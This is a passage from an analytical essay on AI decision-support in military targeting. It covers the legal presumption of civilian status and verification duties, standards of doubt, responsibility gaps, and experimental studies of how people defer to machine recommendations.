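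Article 57(2) requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one" or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

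The duty to verify applies even when nobody has a doubt. Planners who trusted an old map of the school in Minab would have had no doubt to trigger Article 52(3), but the duty to verify would still have required any feasible check that the map was current. The duty to cancel requires more than doubt. A supervisor who is uneasy about how the tubes look has not yet found it "apparent" that the truck is civilian. But the supervisor still has a duty to verify, and suspending the attack gives them time to do so.

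A separate rule, Article 41, protects people who are surrendering or are defenceless because of wounds, if the attacker recognises this or "in the circumstances" should have. A supervisor who looks only at the label "rocket launcher" therefore cannot plead ignorance if the crew's raised hands were plainly visible on the screen.

### Who is bound, and the United States position

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States or Israel, the two countries whose targeting software has provided most of the examples so far.

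Customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, binds them anyway. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, writes that the duty to verify targets is likely customary in both civil wars and wars between states. Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption of civilian status is customary. Michael Schmitt, another contributor to the Articles of War series, holds that Article 50(1) is customary and cites a 2004 appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled, noting that the Red Cross's study of customary law does not list the presumption among its main rules. The United States has weaker grounds for disputing the presumption for objects, because in 1999 it joined a protocol on mines that repeats Article 52(3), and its government had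 told the Senate that the obligation was already customary.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual at first rejected any presumption that persons or objects are protected from attack. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes the 2015 edition's reasons: a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and it could encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders and other decision-makers now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty and added that the manual does not necessarily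 represent the views of the whole US government.

The manual's new text still allows people to attack "even if they have some doubt". They must decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Good faith requires "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out speculation. Knowing only that someone is a man of military age, for example, is not enough. Its examples of precautions include checking how reliable the information is, comparing the location against no-strike lists, and viewing the target with a drone or another sensor. The supervisor of the truck could ask for all of these.

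Charles Dunlap argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that the change to the manual could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts object that it goes further than the treaty because it tells soldiers to start by assuming that everything around them is civilian, while the treaty's rule applies only in cases of doubt. Two members of Congress had instead criticised the manual as too permissive because it required "feasible precautions" rather than "all feasible precautions", and the revision did not change that wording.

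The manual's precautions need people to carry them out, and the Pentagon has since removed many of those people. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) says that Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", which worked to limit harm to civilians. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report, which says that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre cut most of its staff while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) says that the Pentagon may partly restore the wider programme.

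These cuts have legal consequences because the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible. A military that dismisses the people who check targets can carry out fewer checks, so the law may require fewer. But the manual refers to time and resources "reasonably available", which gives a critic grounds to argue that a shortage the attacker created is no excuse.

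### How much doubt is too much

Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed to protect a person or an object. The drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule for persons, partly so that soldiers would understand it more easily, but neither word specifies the amount. In the same series, Arthur van Coller surveyed national military manuals and found that most only adapt the treaty's wording.

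The Special Court for Sierra Leone gave the strictest reading in *Fofana and Kondewa*, where it said that "any doubt" is enough to presume that someone is a civilian. The United Kingdom said when it ratified the treaty that it applies this presumption only where there is "substantial doubt". The Yugoslavia tribunal took a middle position in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, which forbids an attack when the attacker cannot reasonably believe, from the information they have, that the target is a combatant. Harvard's expert manual on air and missile warfare uses a similar test, based on whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

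Other standards specify how much certainty an attack requires. US forces in Iraq carried a card that called for "reasonable certainty", and US policy for counterterrorism strikes has required "near certainty".

The previous section's figures show how these standards differ in practice. When the supervisor had a doubt, the probability that the truck was a launcher was 54 per cent with the less reliable machine and 98.3 per cent with the more reliable one. None of the standards specifies a probability, so the last two columns below give only a plausible reading of them.

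| Standard | Who has used it | Truck at 54% | Truck at 98.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt protects | Special Court for Sierra Leone | Hold | Hold |
| Substantial doubt protects | United Kingdom | Hold | Attack allowed |
| Reasonable doubt protects | Yugoslavia tribunal, Harvard manual | Hold | Attack allowed |
| Reasonable certainty required | US forces in Iraq | Hold | Attack allowed |
| Near certainty required | US counterterrorism policy | Hold | Arguable |
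| Honest belief and feasible precautions required | US Law of War Manual | Depends on what the commander believes | Allowed if the commander believes it |

The dispute matters mainly for the better machine. With the less reliable one, a 46 per cent chance of killing a farmer is too high under almost any of these standards. But under the "any doubt" standard, a supervisor's doubt would always stop the better machine's attack, even though the target is almost certainly real. Schmitt argues that the drafters never intended this and that states have never fought this way.

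Schmitt would also drop the single threshold. Suppose a person walking towards a road with digging tools may be about to bury a bomb, or may be a farmer going to work. Schmitt would have the attacker weigh the military value of the target, if it is real, against the harm of a mistake. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. The threshold in the previous section works the same way, but with numbers. The Red Cross's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting also makes the permitted doubt depend on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that an error would do to either side.

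A sliding scale accounts for the difference between the truck and the incoming missile better than any fixed standard does. But it gives an attacker a reason to overstate a target's value, since a more valuable target needs less proof. The same value also affects how much harm to bystanders the attacker considers acceptable. Nor does a sliding scale resolve a complaint by Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, also in Articles of War. He wrote that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that an adviser now has to invoke a presumption without being able to say what overcomes it.

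### Whose doubt counts

Article 57(2) places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, and the *Galić* test depends on the information available to the person contemplating it. These rules suit a case in which the officer who decides on the attack also observes the target. With Maven, an analyst may have doubts while the commander who makes the decision sees only a label and a score. The commander may then act in good faith, and the failure lies with whoever designed a process that did not pass on the analyst's doubt.

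Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage of using such software. Commanders first decide which class of people or objects they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method for sorting individuals into that class and the features the software will use. The software classifies individuals, and finally someone identifies and locates the person or object to be struck. A false positive can arise at any stage, and the operator at the end sees few of these errors.

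Wolf illustrates this with Lavender, relying on press reports whose accuracy is disputed, including by Israel. According to those reports, the software rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and flagged anyone above a set rating as a suspected member of an armed group. An operator then checked only that the person was male, so the check could catch a mistake only if the software had flagged a woman. Whoever set the threshold decided how much doubt was acceptable for a whole population, so on Wolf's account the duty to verify also applies to that choice.

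The United States has gone further in accepting judgement made in advance. Its delegation to the UN talks said that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh). On this view, a commander can exercise judgement by setting a weapon's limits well before an engagement. That works for doubts the commander can foresee, such as whether to attack vehicles near a village, but not when a supervisor notices something the commander did not anticipate.

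A confidence score is part of the available information and can properly reduce a doubt. Commanders already rely on radar and on reports from people they have never met. But the manual's precautions include reviewing the reliability of information, so a commander who relies on a score should find out whether anyone has tested the software in similar conditions. Even a reliable score for "rocket launcher" does not reduce doubts about surrender or proportionality. Lawyers usually judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have decided. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines whether that standard can survive the use of decision-support software.

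Software is also harder to check when the military does not own it. In the Articles of War series, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask who can still question systems built on commercial satellite images and the judgements of companies such as Palantir, and whether commanders can be expected to know how to do so.

An operator who fires despite a personal doubt may have broken the law by omitting a precaution or by attacking without the required belief. If a drone could photograph the truck again in five minutes and the truck is going nowhere, an operator who fires without the picture has not done everything feasible. If a missile will hit in ten seconds, no further check may be feasible. However many checks came first, an operator who thinks "this is probably a farm truck, but the screen shows 94 per cent" lacks the honest and genuine belief that the US manual demands. An operator who thinks "this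 is a launcher, though the tubes bother me" holds that belief despite some doubt.

The *Galić* test could give the opposite result for the first operator. The test is whether it was reasonable to believe the target was legitimate, and with well-tested software it might have been, even if this operator did not believe it. An operator who completely trusts an untested score would fail the *Galić* test but meet the American requirement of honesty.

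An operator on the loop is in a still weaker position. The commander who switched the weapon on decided on the attack, and the operator's clearest remaining duty is to cancel or suspend it once a mistake becomes apparent. A lawyer could argue that the presumption of civilian status continues until the weapon strikes, so unresolved doubt should also be enough to suspend the attack. The treaty's text supports either reading.

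### Deferring to the more accurate machine

Several of these standards would allow an attack that a careful person might still refuse, so obeying the law does not settle what the supervisor ought to do. The moral case for deferring to the machine is that fewer people would die. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the supervisor, overriding it will add mistakes, which in war kill people. Wood and colleagues cite a 2024 work by Fritz as a general defence of deferring to decision-support software under certain conditions.

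Suppose a supervisor doubts 100 trucks that the reliable machine has flagged, of which about 98 are launchers and 2 are farm trucks. Suppose also that each farm truck carries two civilians, and that one launcher in ten, if spared, goes on to kill five civilians. Deferring to the machine every time kills 4 civilians. If the supervisor always holds fire, the supervisor kills no one, but the spared launchers kill about 49 civilians, 45 more than die under deference.

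The result depends heavily on how dangerous the launchers are. If only one in 200 would go on to kill civilians, holding fire leads to two or three civilian deaths, compared with four from deferring to the machine, even though the machine is still 98 per cent accurate. Accuracy in identifying targets therefore does not prove that deferring saves lives. Target-recommending software also mostly proposes attacks, so operators who habitually defer to it will usually attack. Wood and colleagues list action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, among the human faults that such software may make worse.

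The argument for deferring to the machine is strongest when the supervisor wants to fire and the machine reports no target. In that case the more accurate assessment also supports holding fire, and a supervisor who overrides it risks killing people on weaker evidence.

### Killing without being convinced

One argument against deferring to the machine is that many people think wrongly killing someone is worse than wrongly failing to stop a killing. A supervisor who destroys the farm truck has killed the farmer, while one who spares a launcher has failed to prevent deaths for which its crew is mainly to blame. The legal presumption of civilian status reflects a similar preference. But this distinction is a poor excuse for inaction if the launcher is seconds from firing on a village that the supervisor has a duty to protect. The difference between killing and letting die would also have to matter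 enormously to outweigh 45 extra deaths.

Even where this asymmetry matters, it is a reason to require more certainty before attacking, but not to prefer a human's judgement. Engineers could meet that requirement by making the software flag fewer vehicles.

A different argument gives the supervisor's own doubt a special role. Killing a person needs a justification, and on this view some responsible agent must accept that justification and be ready to answer for it. Few people think it wrong for an artillery crew to fire at a target it never sees, using coordinates from an observer several miles away. This fits the argument because the observer has seen the target and is convinced. The crew can ask what the observer saw, and the observer can answer for a lie or a careless report.

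In the truck case, a classifier replaces the observer. The supervisor is the only person who has looked at the truck, and isn't convinced that it is a launcher. If it turns out to be carrying pipes, the farmer's family can learn the classifier's score, but they won't find anyone involved who judged that the truck was a launcher or believed that killing him was justified.

The case for requiring an officer to be convinced before firing is strongest when the target is a person and waiting carries little risk. It is much weaker when the target is a machine in flight, such as an incoming unmanned missile, because destroying it kills no one and sailors may die while the officer waits to become convinced. The requirement still matters, however, if the officer's doubt is about whether people are on board.

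Someone who favors deferring to the software can reply that a supervisor's conviction may rest on the software's record. A supervisor who knows the software is rarely wrong could accept its result that the truck is a launcher, and be convinced, much as a patient accepts a blood test. This is a good reply when that record is well documented and comes from the same conditions, so it is a poor one when the images come from a new camera angle.

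### Blame without control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled, so nobody seems to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon attacks people who have surrendered, its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, its commander did not choose the victims, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Critics reply that a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon can be held responsible for that choice, as with any other reckless use of force.

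Putting a supervisor in the loop attaches a name to every strike, but it may not close the gap, because that person can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

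A supervisor with 72 seconds for each decision is in the same position. Suppose the truck was carrying pipes, the only image was the one the software had classified, and the supervisor approved the strike at the end of a long shift. Investigators will easily identify who approved it. The supervisor's lawyer will argue, perhaps correctly, that no other check was feasible in 72 seconds. Investigators who accept that argument and look no further will excuse the supervisor without holding anyone else responsible, while those who reject it may punish the supervisor for lacking time that a superior never gave.

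Wolf's stages let the inquiry avoid this choice. It can also ask who set the rating at which the software flagged trucks, who approved it for that camera, and who decided that one person should clear so many targets. Those people had time to think, and more precautions were feasible for them. A supervisor can still be to blame if they had a second camera, a few free minutes and the authority to stop the attack but approved it anyway, because they had real control. The proposed UN rules on meaningful human control are meant to secure those conditions.

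Officers still have little guidance on the standard they must meet. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, asked what standard applies to a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in under 90 seconds. Australia's published doctrine did not yet contain one.

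## What people do when a machine contradicts them

A supervisor who is unsure about the truck may also be unsure of what they saw, and may drop the doubt because the machine's result is clear. The calculations and legal rules above instead treat that doubt as a reason to hold back. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people give up their doubts this way by asking them to identify a target, telling them a machine's answer, and letting them answer again.

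### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone flights over 12 sites. At each site, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four photographs carried a tick, which meant enemy fighters, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered and rated their confidence again before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

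The robot could not process images. The researchers had programmed it to disagree in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not know this, and nobody told them during the task which of their answers were correct. The robot had told them that it was designed for this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

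In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time when the robot agreed with it. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, their decision about whether to kill was the opposite of the one their first answer implied. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent on their first answers and 53.8 per cent, little better than chance, after the robot disagreed.

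The random advice did so much damage because there were only two possible answers, so whenever the robot disagreed with someone who was right, it was wrong. It was wrong about 72 per cent of the time when it disagreed, although half of its answers overall were right.

The second experiment used 423 American adults, who took part online and had an average age of 42. They reversed their identifications even more often, in 67.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

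A lifelike appearance explains little of this. In the first experiment, some students sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and others saw the same robot projected on a screen, but the two groups did not differ in how often they gave way. The second experiment compared an animated humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, and a silent version of that machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications with the silent version and 68 to 69 per cent with the two that talked. The text box is much closer than a talking robot to what a supervisor sees on a targeting screen.

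Less confident people were more likely to defer to the machine. In the first experiment, those who reversed their answer had started with an average confidence of 48.9, compared with 66.0 for those who kept it. An operator who is unsure when the machine's result is clear can easily move from "I'm not sure that is a launcher" to "I'm not sure, so the machine is probably right".

The students who reversed their identification gained little or no confidence by doing so. Their average confidence afterwards was 48.4 in the first experiment, almost exactly where it had started, and in the second it rose slightly, from 50.0 to 54.0. Some had changed from "enemy" to "civilian" and withdrew, while others had changed from "civilian" to "enemy" and fired. If those who fired were no surer than the rest, they would have struggled to claim the "honest and genuine belief" that the US Law of War Manual requires.

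In both experiments, however, participants were less willing to abandon an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more strongly than bad advice to hold fire. Participants were also somewhat more likely to give way to the machine when their first answer was wrong, so their uncertainty did contain some information, but not enough to offset the harm from abandoning so many correct answers.

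### Was it unreasonable to give way?

Holbrook and colleagues describe their results as overtrust, which is clearly right in hindsight, because random advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. But the participants did not know the advice was random. With two possible answers and independent errors, a person who wants to be right should switch whenever the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. A participant who believed the robot was better and was unsure of a particular answer had good reason to switch.

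They had little evidence for that belief. The robot had said what it was designed for, and it had agreed with them in a practice trial. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have grown suspicious of a partner that disagreed half the time.

Disagreeing with the robot in six of 12 trials gave participants only weak evidence that its answers were random. A participant who knew that they were right 72 per cent of the time, and hoped that the robot was right 90 per cent of the time, should have expected about four disagreements. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with a random robot as with a 90 per cent accurate one, so a participant who began with a good opinion of the robot could reasonably have kept it.

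Participants who thought they were guessing could learn nothing from the disagreements. Someone who guesses between two answers will disagree with any adviser half the time, whether the adviser is perfect or useless. The same problem can affect an operator who has lost faith in their judgement. They cannot infer from frequent disagreement that the software has stopped working properly, so they will need feedback on past results or a record of tests.

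The participants' choice was therefore defensible in the laboratory, where they had to fire or withdraw, either action could kill civilians, and nobody would tell them how accurate the robot was. Operators in a real command post have less of an excuse, because they can ask how accurate a system is and can often refuse to approve an attack until someone answers.

Some earlier experiments produced deference that is harder to defend. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) asked 1,500 people to imagine a police officer with one minute to work out which of six people in a room was a terrorist. The only clues were how many Facebook friends each person had and how often they posted. Two of the six were average on both, and almost nobody picked either unprompted. When participants learned that an AI had chosen one of those two, 35 per cent chose the same person.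 In a laboratory version, 55 people watched a humanoid robot make that choice, and over 85 per cent agreed with it. When the researchers told them that the choice made no sense, they replied that the robot must have known something humans could not know.

The terrorist puzzle had no right answer, and Klichowski did not test advice from a human. People often copy one another when they have no other basis for a decision, so these results cannot show that AI has any special influence. The later drone task was a better test because people could do it fairly well on their own.

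### Friend or enemy aircraft

Earlier research on automation bias mostly used small American samples, often of pilots. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a short list of features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

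After each answer, most participants received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The rate varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know a little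 about AI and think they understand it but do not yet know where it fails. The figure for the top of the index comes from relatively few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9.

Success in practice also made people more independent. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. The best performers changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still being tested, while the worst performers treated the two alike.

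The description of the AI's testing strongly affected people whose general trust in AI was above average, but had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people more often than a well-tested AI did, but when the adviser was still in training, people preferred the AI.

Changing an answer is not in itself a sign of bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice that is right half the time. People who are good at the task, as soldiers should be, have much more to lose by giving way.

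### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The researchers thought that training for fast-moving battles might make the cadets rely too much on machines, but that having studied AI and expecting to use it in combat might have the opposite effect.

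The cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of all the rounds in which they received advice, compared with 23 per cent for the public.

These rates are lower than those in the drone task partly because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted people about half the time, regardless of their skill. Doubling each rate therefore gives an upper limit on how often people gave way when the adviser disagreed with them.

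| Participants | Adviser | Gave way when contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| 135 students | Robot giving random answers | 58% |
| 423 American adults | Robot giving random answers | 67% |
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | AI or analyst, right about half the time | 46% at most |
| 702 young people with some university education | AI or analyst, right about half the time | 46% at most |
| 236 West Point cadets | AI or analyst, right about half the time | 28% at most |

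The tasks probably explain much of the difference. People identifying aircraft had rules to apply and could see from their practice scores how well they applied them. People in the drone task had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second.

The cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Neither factor clearly affected the young members of the public. The cadets' response was sensible, because a record of testing is one of the few things an operator can use to judge a machine. But in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets changed their answer more often on the researchers' word alone, so an official who told them that a system had passed its tests could presumably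 have had the same effect, whatever the tests had covered.

Kahn and colleagues also measured how often people followed wrong AI advice and rejected correct advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

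Both pairs of figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but only about half of those rounds had wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues analysed the wrong-advice rounds alone, they estimated that the public had an 18.2 per cent chance of following the advice and the cadets an 8.3 per cent chance. By the same reasoning, both groups "rejected" about 90 per cent of the right advice they received. That much distrust is hard to believe, and many of these people had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The study is therefore good evidence that the cadets followed less bad advice, but weak evidence about whether they rejected good advice that would have helped them.

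The cadets may have resisted bad advice more than the public did simply because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores in their model and the difference in resistance remained. This counts against the explanation, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

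The two groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from the later date. The cadets were also mostly men from one country, while the comparison group was mostly women from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think military education made the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

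The cadets also differed from serving operators. They were about 22 and had volunteered for very little course credit, and most had not yet led soldiers. An officer who has used a targeting system every day for a year may have come to trust it much more, or much less.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions using a replica of a real military targeting system's interface. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. A more detailed explanation of the recommendation reduced the aversion. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the researchers reported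 no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

These results can be consistent with the drone experiments. The students had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's answer, while the Israeli personnel were judging a kind of decision they knew something about. Both studies also suggest that people become more careful about a machine's advice when following it could kill civilians.

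It is harder to say whether the Israeli personnel were too cautious. Requiring more certainty before a strike that could kill many civilians is good judgement, and both the cost threshold and the law support it. That requirement should apply equally to recommendations from software and human analysts. Treating the software's recommendations as weaker evidence is a mistake only if they are at least as reliable as the analysts'. Treating Maven's recommendations this way would have been right, given its performance in the Pentagon's 2024 figures.

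### Moral advice from a robot

The doubts in these experiments were mostly about what an object was, but Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied a decision that no sensor could settle. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a talking robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

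The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from the deaths of all the soldiers and no civilians, about 6 million people in total, to the deaths of all the civilians and no soldiers, about 4 million. The other three options divided the deaths between the two groups. Each cadet chose first without advice, then again after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths.

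Many of the cadets who worked with the robot rejected its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called it useful for intelligence but said they did not particularly trust its advice. One cadet with a human assistant called the assistant an idiot, but none in that group doubted that a person could reason about morality.

The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the person did. After the advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their choice (48.8 per cent), as did 10 of the 21 with a person (47.6 per cent). Very few cadets wrote that they had simply followed the assistant. They mostly gave other reasons, such as the lower number of deaths, which was also the assistant's reason. A supervisor can therefore make the choice a machine recommended and sincerely deny having deferred to it.

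When the assistant reversed its advice, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less.

Tossell and colleagues take this as a sign that people reassert their own values when prompted. But the advice to protect civilians always came last, so the cadets may instead have been following the latest advice. The groups were also so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points between the robot's influence and the person's. The study shows that a machine can change a moral choice even among people who say machines should not make one, but it does not show that machines and people are equally persuasive.

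The moral dilemma also differs from the aircraft task, in which the West Point cadets could check bad advice against the shape of a wing. A supervisor who thinks an attack is disproportionate has nothing similar to check against, and the machine's recommendation may be the only definite information on the screen.

### What people say they want

Surveys show that the public wants people to keep control over lethal force. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from studying satellite images for supply routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

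Respondents in every country rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but only British respondents rated it below the middle of the scale, at 3.89. People were more willing to accept AI that identified targets for air strikes or suggested ways to attack during combat, both of which leave the decision to a person.

People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were more likely to oppose the autonomous lethal system, but this belief had almost no bearing on support for military AI overall. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some people may think their own army cannot do without a dangerous technology.

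The public therefore places a lot of weight on having a person make the final decision. Participants in the drone experiments had that role, and most of them reversed their decision when a robot giving random advice disagreed. The results show that public support for human control is little evidence of how well a human will exercise it, though they don't show that anyone was inconsistent, since the two groups were different people. Someone who rates target-finding software as acceptable because a person will check its results is assuming that the person will sometimes disagree with it.

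Officers' stated attitudes are more conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a specific combination of technical performance, military purpose and human oversight. Like the West Point cadets, they did not trust a machine simply because it was a machine. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko warned that too little trust is also harmful, because it can slow the approval of targets and affect the outcome of a war.

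But the officers were describing how they would feel about a system with certain features, with no target to identify and no machine to contradict them. That matters because if someone had asked Tossell's cadets only whether they trusted a robot's moral advice, many would have said no, and their answers would have poorly predicted what they did.

### What simulated tasks cannot show about combat

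In both the drone and aircraft tasks, people had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. Supervisors of targeting software usually see the machine's label and score as soon as they look at the image, so they may never form an opinion for the machine to contradict. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much machines influence people in practice. Some designers have tried hiding the machine's result until the person has answered, as the experiments did.

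The machines in these tasks were also wrong far more often than any army would knowingly accept. An operator who sees hundreds of correct results in a row may stop looking closely, and an experiment with 10 or 12 rounds can't reproduce that. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better machines could therefore leave supervisors less able to catch the remaining errors. Operators who learn what happened after each strike might do better than these participants, who got no feedback once the real rounds began. But reports of the outcome may be slow or wrong, particularly if the army assumes that everyone it killed was a combatant.

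Nobody in these studies was tired from a long shift, afraid of an incoming missile or facing a court martial. It is unclear whether these pressures would make people defer to a machine more or less. Fear may make people accept any clear answer, but responsibility for real deaths may make them look more carefully. Holbrook and colleagues describe their task as demanding but not particularly stressful, and call for tests on soldiers and police officers in more realistic conditions.

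Participants also worked without a commander. Military superiors decide how many targets an operator must clear, what score is high enough and what happens to people who hold up an attack. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures might instruct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed those instructions would make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, but better operator training would not fix them. Kahn and colleagues also doubt early reports that operators using Lavender had only seconds to decide on each strike. They think Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, an experiment on individual operators would miss the most important decision, which is the commanders' choice of that level.

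Most of the choices in these tasks were also simpler than a supervisor's. People in the drone and aircraft experiments had two options and could not ask for another photograph, call a colleague or wait five minutes. Those are often the best responses to a doubt, but the experiments did not measure how often people would use them. Kahn and colleagues also required participants to enter an answer in every round, so they could not test failures to act when a system gives no warning. Their results therefore don't cover the supervisor on the loop, who lets an attack go ahead by doing nothing.

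## Interface designs that have been tested

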